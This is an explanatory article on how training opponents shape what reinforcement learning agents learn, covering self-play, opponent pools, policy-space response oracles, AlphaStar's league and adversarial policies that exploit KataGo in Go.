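# How the choice of training opponent shapes what learning agents and language models learn

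## What a training opponent is and why it matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. When the task involves other players, the agent practises with a training opponent, or a training partner if the players share a goal. This other player can be a few hand-written rules, a neural network that has stopped learning, a copy of the agent, or another program that is still learning. All of the agent's experience comes from games with these players, so its behaviour depends on how they play as well as on the rules of the game.

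A language model can also be an agent in this sense. Its input describes the game so far, the text it produces is its move, and fine-tuning (further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text) adjusts it towards higher reward. It starts its first game with habits learned from that text, whereas a game-playing network trained from scratch starts by making more or less random moves.

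### Learning from reward

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the usual set-up for a learning agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent chooses by a rule called its policy, which gives each available action a probability in every state. One complete run, such as a single game of chess, is called an episode. The agent usually starts without knowing how the environment responds to its actions, so it has to try actions whose value is uncertain as well as repeat those that have already brought rewards.

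Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Later rewards often count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ has two equivalent readings. One is the weight given to future rewards, so an agent with γ near 0 optimizes only for the next reward. The other is the probability that the game continues after each step. With γ = 0.9, the game has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each step and lasts ten steps on average. Albrecht and colleagues treat γ as part of the problem rather than a setting to tune, because changing it can change which policy is best.

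To a learning agent, another player's reply is part of what happens after a move. Suppose a tic-tac-toe opponent always overlooks one particular threat. A cautious player would still avoid any position from which it could lose. A learner that keeps winning from such a position will steer towards it, which is correct play against this opponent but loses to anyone who sees the threat. Overfitting to an opponent means learning behaviour that works against the training opponent but fails against others.

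### What can fill the other seat

The simplest choice is a fixed opponent, whose policy stays the same throughout training. As *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the agent can then treat the other players as part of an unchanging environment, which makes the problem an ordinary single-agent one. Standard methods apply, and a rising win rate means that the agent has improved. However, the agent sees only the situations that this opponent's play leads to, and once it wins every game, it has little left to learn.

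A fixed opponent is either a script or a frozen model, meaning a trained network that no longer updates. A script takes little computation to run and is easy to inspect, but somebody has to write a good one, which is hard in a complicated game. A frozen model can play far better than a script, or more like a person if it learned from human games, but it needs more computation per move and its weaknesses are harder to see in advance.

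A learning opponent updates its own policy while the agent trains. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If the first player comes to favour paper, the second learns to favour scissors, which gives the first a reason to move to rock, and so on. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can fall even though its own policy has not changed. The convergence guarantees of single-agent methods also no longer hold. Albrecht and colleagues add that the convergence proofs that do exist cover only restricted cases, some limited to two players with two actions each. The advantage of a separate learner is that it can get harder to beat as the agent improves, without anyone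 having to design the opposition.

Self-play removes the need for a second learner. The term sometimes means only that all players use the same learning algorithm, but here it means that an agent plays against its own policy, current or earlier. The opponent is then always about as strong as the agent, and experience from both seats can train a single network if the two roles are alike. But a copy shares the agent's blind spots, so if neither side ever tries a certain attack, neither learns to defend against it. The agent can also forget. A policy that has adapted to its newest copy may no longer beat a much earlier one, just as a player who switches from paper to rock becomes vulnerable to paper again. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting as well-known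 faults of self-play.

Most remedies either make the opponent change more slowly or train the agent against a wider range of opponents. *ColosseumRL* (2019), a software framework for games with several players, has a scheme for each. In the first, the agent plays frozen copies of itself, and newer copies replace them only once it wins a set share of games, 50% or 80%. In the second, the framework keeps the last 4 or 16 versions of the agent and draws each opponent from them, with an 80% chance of choosing the latest and a 20% chance of choosing one of the others. The second scheme is a variant of fictitious self-play, in which the agent learns to do well against the whole mixture of its past policies. Many of those old versions are too weak for the agent to learn anything from, so a prioritised variant draws the harder ones more often.

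An opponent pool can also hold agents that learned separately, scripts, or models from other sources. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a framework for all these schemes, consisting of a population of policies and, for each learner, a rule that sets how likely it is to meet each member. Plain self-play puts all the probability on the newest copy. A fixed opponent is a population of one that never changes. A broad pool spreads the probability, so the agent has to find a policy that does well on average over the mixture. This takes more computation, and the pool protects the agent only to the extent that its members differ, so fifty opponents with the same habit offer little more protection than one.

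### Best responses, equilibria and a guarantee with narrow limits

How much the choice of training opponent matters depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, the players' rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. Games in between are called mixed-motive because the players' interests only partly overlap. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does.

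A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. If U(π, ρ) is the expected return of policy π against opponent ρ, then π is a best response to ρ when no other policy π′ has a higher U(π′, ρ). Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent approximates a best response to it. Whether a policy is a best response to ρ does not depend on how it performs against other opponents, so there may be several best responses that earn the same against ρ but very different amounts against others.

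A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Suppose the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the first player an expected return of v. The second player can't raise its own return by changing policy, and since one side's gain is the other's loss, it can't push the first player's return below v. The first player can therefore keep its equilibrium policy against any opponent, including those it never met in training, and expect at least v.

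In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move with probability 1/3, and v is 0. This policy breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock, whom a best response would beat every time. Equilibrium play is therefore safe, but it does not always win the most against a weak opponent.

The guarantee fails once the game has a third player, even if the rewards still sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and each then expects 0. But if two of them always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. This can happen because an equilibrium only rules out gains from one player switching alone, and here two players switched together.

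Failure is simpler in cooperative games, where players can learn incompatible conventions. Albrecht and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. The game has an equilibrium where both choose A and another where both choose B. If a player from the first equilibrium meets a player from the second, both receive 0, even though each has learned its own convention perfectly.

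This is the theoretical case for self-play in two-player zero-sum games. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training methods for the strategy game StarCraft II, describes play against sampled past versions of the agent as a way to approximate a Nash equilibrium. No opponent, including one never met in training, could exploit an agent that reached the equilibrium. In a large game, training may stop well short of that point, which weakens the guarantee by the amount the best opponent can still gain. In cooperative and mixed-motive games, even a perfect equilibrium does not determine how well the agent will do with someone new.

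### The repeated prisoner's dilemma, worked through

In the best-known social dilemma, what is worth learning can depend completely on the training opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the dilemma with caps. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both cooperate, each ends with 3. If both defect, each keeps 1. A lone defector ends with both caps, worth 4, and a lone cooperator ends with 0.

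Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Repetition changes this only if the other player reacts to the agent's past moves. Against a player who always cooperates, constant defection earns 4 points per round and constant cooperation earns 3. Against one who always defects, they earn 1 and 0. Against one who tosses a coin, they average 2.5 and 1.5. None of these opponents reacts, so defecting earns one point more than cooperating in every round, and always defecting is the best response to all three.

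Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Its next move depends only on the agent's last one, so the agent faces a small single-agent problem with two states, one in which tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. Starting from the first round, the agent has only three courses of play to compare.

- Constant cooperation earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).
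- Constant defection earns 4 once and 1 ever after: 4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1 − γ).
- Alternation, starting with a defection, earns 4, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 4 again: 4 + 4γ² + 4γ⁴ + … = 4/(1 − γ²).

Cooperation is at least as good as constant defection when 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, or γ ≥ 1/3. Cooperation is at least as good as alternation when 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4/(1 − γ²). Multiplying by 1 − γ² gives 3(1 + γ) ≥ 4, so again γ ≥ 1/3. At exactly γ = 1/3, all three strategies earn 4.5.

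The two thresholds agree because each act of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, when tit-for-tat cooperates in return. That later gain is worth 3γ now, which is enough to offset the loss once γ reaches 1/3. If γ is the chance of another round, a γ of 1/3 means the game lasts one and a half rounds on average, so cooperation can be worthwhile even when games are short.

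At γ = 0.9 the total expected returns are as follows.

| Agent's policy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against a random player | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 35.3 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 19.5 | 30 |

An agent that learns to defect against any of the first three opponents will earn 13 against tit-for-tat, when it could have earned 30. Training against tit-for-tat is flawed too, though less obviously, because always cooperating and playing tit-for-tat both earn the full 30, so the final score does not show which one the agent has learned. Against a constant defector, always cooperating earns 0 and tit-for-tat earns 9. Exploration makes the problem worse, because after a stray defection the best response to tit-for-tat is to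 cooperate again immediately, even while it retaliates. An agent that practises this often enough has reason to cooperate unconditionally, and any opponent that does not reciprocate can then exploit it.

Training against a pool of opponents changes the best policy again. Suppose the agent meets a constant cooperator half the time and tit-for-tat the other half. Always cooperating averages 30 and always defecting averages 26.5. A policy that defects once, cooperates once and watches the reply can tell which opponent it has, then defect against the cooperator and cooperate with tit-for-tat. It averages 33.7. This pool therefore rewards the agent for identifying its opponent, which no single fixed opponent would have taught it to do.

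Self-play can lead to either cooperation or defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit-for-tat is in equilibrium with itself when players give enough weight to future payoffs, and that constant defection is also in equilibrium with itself. An agent that begins with nearly random moves faces a copy that also moves nearly at random, and the best response to a random player is to defect. Early learning therefore moves both players towards mutual defection, where each earns 10 instead of the 30 from mutual cooperation, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. One proposed way out is opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions change what the other player learns.

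### Testing with other opponents

Games against the training opponent show whether the agent has learned anything, and they are usually the first result researchers report. But they cannot reveal whether the agent has overfit to that opponent. For example, the defector in the table scores a perfect 40 against the constant cooperator it trained against.

A held-out opponent is one that researchers use only for testing, never for training. How much such a test proves depends on how far the new opponent differs from the old one in the respects that matter. The same defector would get the best possible score in held-out tests against the constant defector and the random player, and only the third test, against tit-for-tat, would reveal its weakness.

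Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, often runs of the same method with different random starting points. In the game of matching A or B, every pair that trained together might score 10. If half the runs settled on A and half on B, agents from different runs would average about 5. The gap shows how much the agents rely on conventions they developed with their training partners, and joint-policy correlation measures it. Cross-play is most informative when players have to coordinate. It misses any habit that the training method produces in every run, because agents that share the habit will still play well together.

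A harsher test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new one solely to beat it. This follows Albrecht and colleagues' procedure for checking a Nash equilibrium, which is to hold the other policies fixed, compute a best response, and see whether it gains anything. The gain from a best response is the agent's exploitability. An exploiter that wins proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because the exploiter may have searched too little. The exploiter also looks for the worst case, which ordinary opponents may never find. The test makes little sense for cooperative games, since a partner trained to spoil the joint score can usually do so whatever the agent has learned.

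Tests with people matter most for agents that will eventually play or work with people. These tests are slow and expensive, so the number of games is often small and chance affects the results more. People also differ in skill and follow conventions that agents trained only with each other may never have seen. They learn during the test too, so an agent whose policy no longer changes may win its first ten games against someone and lose the next ten, once that person has worked out the agent's pattern.

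## Laser tag: agents trained together that do worse with strangers

Two agents that learn only by playing each other can come to rely on each other's habits, even when they are opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured this reliance in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They studied independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent has its own network and treats the other agent as part of its surroundings. Their measure, joint-policy correlation, is the gap between agents' scores with their training opponents and their scores in cross-play.

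### The game and the matrix

Laser tag takes place on a small grid with walls. Each agent sees 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. At each step it can turn, move, sidestep, stand still or fire a beam of light in the direction it faces. A second hit tags the target, which sends it back to a starting point and earns the shooter one point. The target loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum, and a pair's combined score is the number of times they tag each other in 1,000 steps.

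Lanctot and colleagues ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of chance events. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 for 100 games and recorded the average combined scores in a matrix, with a row for each player 1 and a column for each player 2. The diagonal shows the scores of pairs that trained together, and the other cells show the scores of pairs of strangers.

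On the smallest map, the diagonal averaged 30.44 and the other cells 20.03. The proportional loss is the difference divided by the diagonal average:

(30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342, or 34.2%

Differences in skill between runs cannot explain this gap. Each policy appears once on the diagonal and as often off it as every other policy, so an unusually strong policy raises both averages. The strangers had also trained with the same algorithm, on the same map and for the same amount of practice. The loss was greater on larger maps, where agents see less of the grid, and reached 71.7% on the largest, where pairs that had trained together averaged 20.15 and strangers averaged 5.71.

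The combined score does not show why the agents did worse with strangers. An agent might, for example, have learned to wait where its training opponent usually passes, and so miss a stranger who takes another route. Strangers might also be harder to hit. Either way, part of what the agents learned was specific to one opponent.

In two other games on similar grids, agents did almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. In gathering, agents collect apples for a point each, and the apples grow back at a fixed rate. In pathfinding, both agents earn a point once both have reached their destinations. Strangers scored 0.3% less than training partners in gathering and 2.2% less in pathfinding. The researchers think this is probably because neither game requires much coordination. The way to the nearest apple is much the same whoever else is on the map, and although the pathfinding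 reward depends on both players, each just walks to its own destination. A best response to one player is therefore close to a best response to any other, so agents have little opportunity to overfit to their training partners.

### Chasing the latest opponent, or the average one

Continually changing the opponent does not always solve this problem. In rock-paper-scissors, training each new policy to beat the latest one leads from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each round of training looks like progress because the new policy beats the one before it, but the fourth policy is the same as the first, and each policy would lose every game to some opponent.

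In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's whole record instead of only the latest move, as if the opponent picked a past move at random. Suppose two players use it in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Both open with rock and keep their current move when two moves look equally good. They switch to paper and play it until scissors does better against the record. After one rock and three papers, scissors would win three-quarters of the time and lose one-quarter, averaging 0.5, while paper would average only 0.25. Both players then switch to scissors, and the game continues as follows.

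| Rounds played | Latest run of moves | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best response to the record | Its average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 papers | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 scissors | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 9 rocks | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 12 papers | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |
| 109 | 24 scissors | 28, 36, 45 | Rock | 0.083 |
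| 9,964 | 243 rocks | 3,403, 3,240, 3,321 | Paper | 0.008 |

The players still cycle, in ever longer runs, because a longer record takes more rounds to shift. But the record approaches one-third of each move, which is the equilibrium. The last column shows the exploitability of the average policy, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The current move never becomes safe, because anyone who knew that the players were in the middle of a run of 243 rocks could win with paper every time. An agent that learns this way therefore has to play the average of its past policies rather than its latest one.

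*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved that convergence is at least this fast in rock-paper-scissors and a family of larger versions, if both players start alike. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but it can take far longer. The mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the square-root rate holds in all of these games. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) presented a game that converges more slowly, with ten moves per player and no ties after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then presented games that are slower still. In one with 20 moves per player, reducing exploitability tenfold takes about ten thousand times as many rounds.

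Outside zero-sum games, the average strategy in fictitious play may never settle. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, even the weak ones. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more general method, policy-space response oracles, which can weight policies by how they perform against each other. An oracle is any procedure that finds a best response, and here it is reinforcement learning.

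1. Give each player one starting policy, which moves at random.
2. Play the stored policies against each other in every combination and enter their average scores in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each stored policy.
4. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn afresh from the others' mixtures in every game. The stored policies themselves stay fixed.
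5. Store the new policies, play the games needed to complete the table, and return to step 3.

Several older methods differ only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the endless cycle from rock to paper to scissors, and equal weights give fictitious play. Double oracle solves the table as a small game and uses its Nash equilibrium as the mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle finishes quickly. If the set of policies contains only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium of the smaller game is to play paper every time, so the best response is scissors. With scissors added, the payoff table covers the whole game, and the equilibrium is to play each move one-third of the time. But the method needed every move in the game, which would be impractical with billions of possible policies. It works in large games only if a small set of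 policies can represent the rest well enough.

An equilibrium mixture can also give some stored policies zero probability, so the new policy never practises against them. Lanctot and colleagues gave every stored policy a minimum probability because they wanted agents that could cope with a wide range of opponents.

The full method is slow because each new policy learns from scratch and can't start until the previous one finishes. For laser tag, the researchers used a faster variant, deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once. Level 0 moves at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of opponents that includes the levels below it. The levels exchange copies of their policies through a shared disk, so an agent sometimes practises against a slightly outdated opponent. Each level adjusts its mixture as the results of individual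 games come in, so the method needs no payoff table.

With ten levels, the loss on the smallest map fell from 34.2% to 5.5%. The table gives the average combined scores on all three maps.

| Map | Independent: training opponent | Independent: stranger | Loss | Ten levels: training opponent | Ten levels: stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
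| Middle | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13.1% |
| Largest | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The losses given here for the middle map are calculated from the paper's average scores. The paper prints 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match those averages. The improvement is large on either set of figures, and it came from higher scores with strangers. On the largest map, scores with strangers nearly tripled, while scores with the training opponent fell by only 7%. Most of the benefit on that map came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

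These results are for agents that draw from their whole mixture of policies. When agents used only the top-level policy, the loss rose to 14.7% on the smallest map, as the rock-paper-scissors example would suggest, but fell slightly, to 11.8%, on the largest.

The wider training also lowered scores where there was little overfitting to correct. Pairs trained with the hierarchy scored 5% less than independent learners in gathering and 17% less in pathfinding, even when playing with their own training partners.

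Lanctot and colleagues found another trade-off in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck. A neural-network version of fictitious play came closer to an equilibrium and eventually became harder to exploit than their agents. But their agents had practised exploiting particular policies, and they won more against a set of fixed opponents.

### What the full method costs

Much of the computing time can go into the payoff table. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-player game in which each player has just added a tenth policy. There are now 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations, and 9⁴ = 6,561 are already in the table. At 1,000 games for each of the 3,439 new combinations, filling the gaps takes about 3.4 million games, while training one best response takes about 10,000. The paper's method skips these games and uses a rough table built from results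 during training. It also limits the number of policies, discarding a weak one whenever it adds another. In the paper's tests, it ran 1.8 to 6.2 times as fast as the standard method, with the largest gain in a three-player game, and its policies performed better too.

In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) reduce the number of games needed for training. They record one set of games and train every player's new policy on it. This works poorly if the recorded games contain only the old policies' habits, so the players sometimes try moves from the policies still in training. In Leduc poker, this method was nearly as accurate as the standard one and used half as many training games.

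A third approach is to add fewer, better-chosen policies. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the payoff table alone, there is a game in which the method either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every possible strategy first. Their method trains several candidates and keeps the one that would leave the enlarged pool least exploitable. In the 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, it reduced the pool's estimated exploitability to 0.046, compared with 0.193 for the standard method after the same amount of play.

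### Territory Paint Wars: a random opponent in one game out of five

A much simpler safeguard is to play some of the training games against a fixed opponent. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) tested this in a game where two agents move around a 10 × 10 board and paint the tiles they step on. An agent can also lock a tile so that the other can't repaint it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Singh calls the training self-play, but the two agents had separate networks and learned at the same time, as in laser tag.

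The first agent won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and Singh traced this to five programming and design errors. One was a bonus for locked tiles so large that it made every other reward negligible. After Singh corrected the errors, a new agent won 73.5% of its games against the random player at episode 8,000. By episode 12,000, its win rate had fallen to 21.6%, far below the 50% a second random player would have achieved.

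This did not show in the training results, because the agent kept winning about half its games against its training opponent. In a game with equal sides, a 50% win rate shows only that the two players are evenly matched. It stays the same whether both improve or both become so specialised in countering each other that neither can beat anyone else.

Singh then replaced the training opponent with the random player in 20% of episodes. Over ten runs with different seeds, the agents won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random player at episode 12,000, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. The weakest won 55.7% and the strongest 93.9%.

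This is good evidence that the agents could still beat a random player, but weaker evidence that they could handle strangers. The later agents had trained against the random player, while the agent that collapsed had not, and Singh did not test the later agents against skilled players from other runs. The comparison also includes only one run without mixing, and it covers one game and one learning algorithm.

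Mixing in a random opponent was not enough by itself. In another single run, Singh kept the random opponent but stopped scaling the network's inputs to a common range. By episode 8,400, that agent had won 97% to 100% of its recent games against its training opponent, but it finished with a 12.6% win rate against the random player.

More variety can also slow learning down. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training opponents for a card game. Agents trained against current copies of themselves had higher win rates than agents trained against saved earlier versions, by 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points across two learning algorithms. With one of those algorithms, agents trained only against a script called Smart did worse than the self-play agents, even in games against Smart. The paper's explanation is that a current copy improves along with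 the learner, while a pool of older versions challenges it less. However, these win rates do not measure exploitability.

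## StarCraft II and Go: self-play and opponents trained to find its weaknesses

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, in real time and with much of the map hidden. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units. Strategies counter one another, so an agent that trains only against its newest copy can cycle through strategies without improving overall, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind instead trained its agent AlphaStar against a league (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The league was a growing pool of opponents, like the one in policy-space response oracles, but some of its members trained only to find the others' weaknesses.

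### Main agents and exploiters

Every agent in the league began as a network trained to imitate people on 971,000 recorded games. It then learned from wins and losses, with a penalty for drifting too far from human play. The league periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent and kept it available as an opponent. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, producing almost 900 frozen copies.

The three main agents, one for each race, were the ones DeepMind meant to use. Vinyals and colleagues had them play 35% of their games against the current main agents, which is self-play, and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and old main agents that the current ones could no longer beat.

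Three main exploiters trained only against the three main agents, including earlier, easier versions of them when an exploiter won too rarely to learn much. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset it to the original human-imitating network. The reset made the exploiter more likely to find a different weakness.

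Six league exploiters trained against frozen players from the whole league, looking for strategies that none of those players could beat. Each time the league stored a copy of a league exploiter, that exploiter had a one-in-four chance of starting again. Both kinds of exploiter needed only one strategy that worked, even if it was easy to beat once an opponent knew about it.

### Choosing opponents by how often they win

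AlphaStar's league used prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks harder past players more often as opponents. If p is the agent's probability of beating an opponent, the league selects that opponent with probability proportional to f(p). The usual choice was f(p) = (1 − p)ᵏ, where a larger k concentrates more games on the hardest opponents.

Suppose k is 2 and the pool has three players, which the agent beats with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The table also shows a second rule, f(p) = p(1 − p), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. The league used this second rule for main exploiters and struggling main agents.

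| Agent's chance of winning | Share with equal weights | Share with (1 − p)² | Share with p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The difference between equal and squared weights matters most when one new exploiter joins a large pool. Suppose an agent beats 899 players 90% of the time and the newcomer 10% of the time. With equal weights, it meets the newcomer once in 900 games on average and can ignore it with almost no effect on its overall win rate. If each opponent is weighted by the square of the agent's loss rate against it, the newcomer's share rises to 0.81/(899 × 0.01 + 0.81), or about one game in 12.

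### Strength and worst-case results

Vinyals and colleagues compared training opponents in a smaller experiment, with one map and only Protoss players. They measured strength by Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. They measured worst-case performance by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

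| Training opponents | Strength (Elo) | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equally weighted (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent, but on average it lost more often than not to at least one earlier version of itself. Fictitious self-play largely prevented this forgetting but produced a much weaker agent for the same amount of training. Splitting training evenly between the two methods produced the strongest agent and the least forgetting.

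Exploiters improved the results further. The 1,540 in the last row is for main agents alone, and it rose to 1,693 with main exploiters and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The worst-case measure for these leagues was relative population performance, which plays one league's least exploitable mixture of players against another's. It rose from 6% for main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds. The full league needed much more hardware, since nine of its twelve agents were exploiters and each used as much as a main agent.

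The stored StarCraft II players also formed many cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 such trios that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. The newer main agents consistently beat the older ones, so the main agents seem to have improved without cycling.

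Two tests used opponents from outside the league. In the first, the main agents played 17 held-out agents that had learned particular human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units, and did better against them as training went on. In the second, AlphaStar played people anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. The human-imitating network it started from ranked above 84%.

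These results also depended on training data from human games. In the smaller experiment, an agent that learned without human data reached an Elo of only 149. A league can prepare an agent only for strategies that some member discovers, and random exploration discovers very few in a game with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

Most people who played AlphaStar on the server did not know they were playing it and had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games therefore do not measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Researchers have measured exploitability directly in Go.

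### How KataGo learns from itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A group with no empty point next to it is captured and removed from the board.

KataGo is a free Go program that learns without human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) adapted the method from DeepMind's AlphaZero and reduced the computation it needed by a factor of about 50. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training repeats the following steps.

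1. Before each move, a tree search tries out promising continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. One such evaluation is called a visit.
2. The program plays the move that the search favours, for both sides, until the game ends.
3. The network learns to predict the search's preferred moves and the winner of the game.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

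The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can keep learning from them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that the strongest version at the time played like a weak professional without search, and better than any person when its search used 128 visits per move.

### An attacker trained against a frozen copy

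Wang and colleagues kept that version frozen and trained a new agent only to beat it. The attacker used KataGo's own training method with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to choose the move instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would. This required running KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

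A beginner that loses every game to a superhuman player learns very little, so the attacker started training against early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold, first 50% and later 75%. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually gave KataGo more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation that KataGo had used. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker won because KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, those stones kept that territory from counting. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

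Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the corrected version of KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker first places a small group of stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, and Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might see this. But KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

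The attack also worked with the correction switched off, as the following results show.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but a search of 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In five positions where KataGo had made the mistake that lost the game, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

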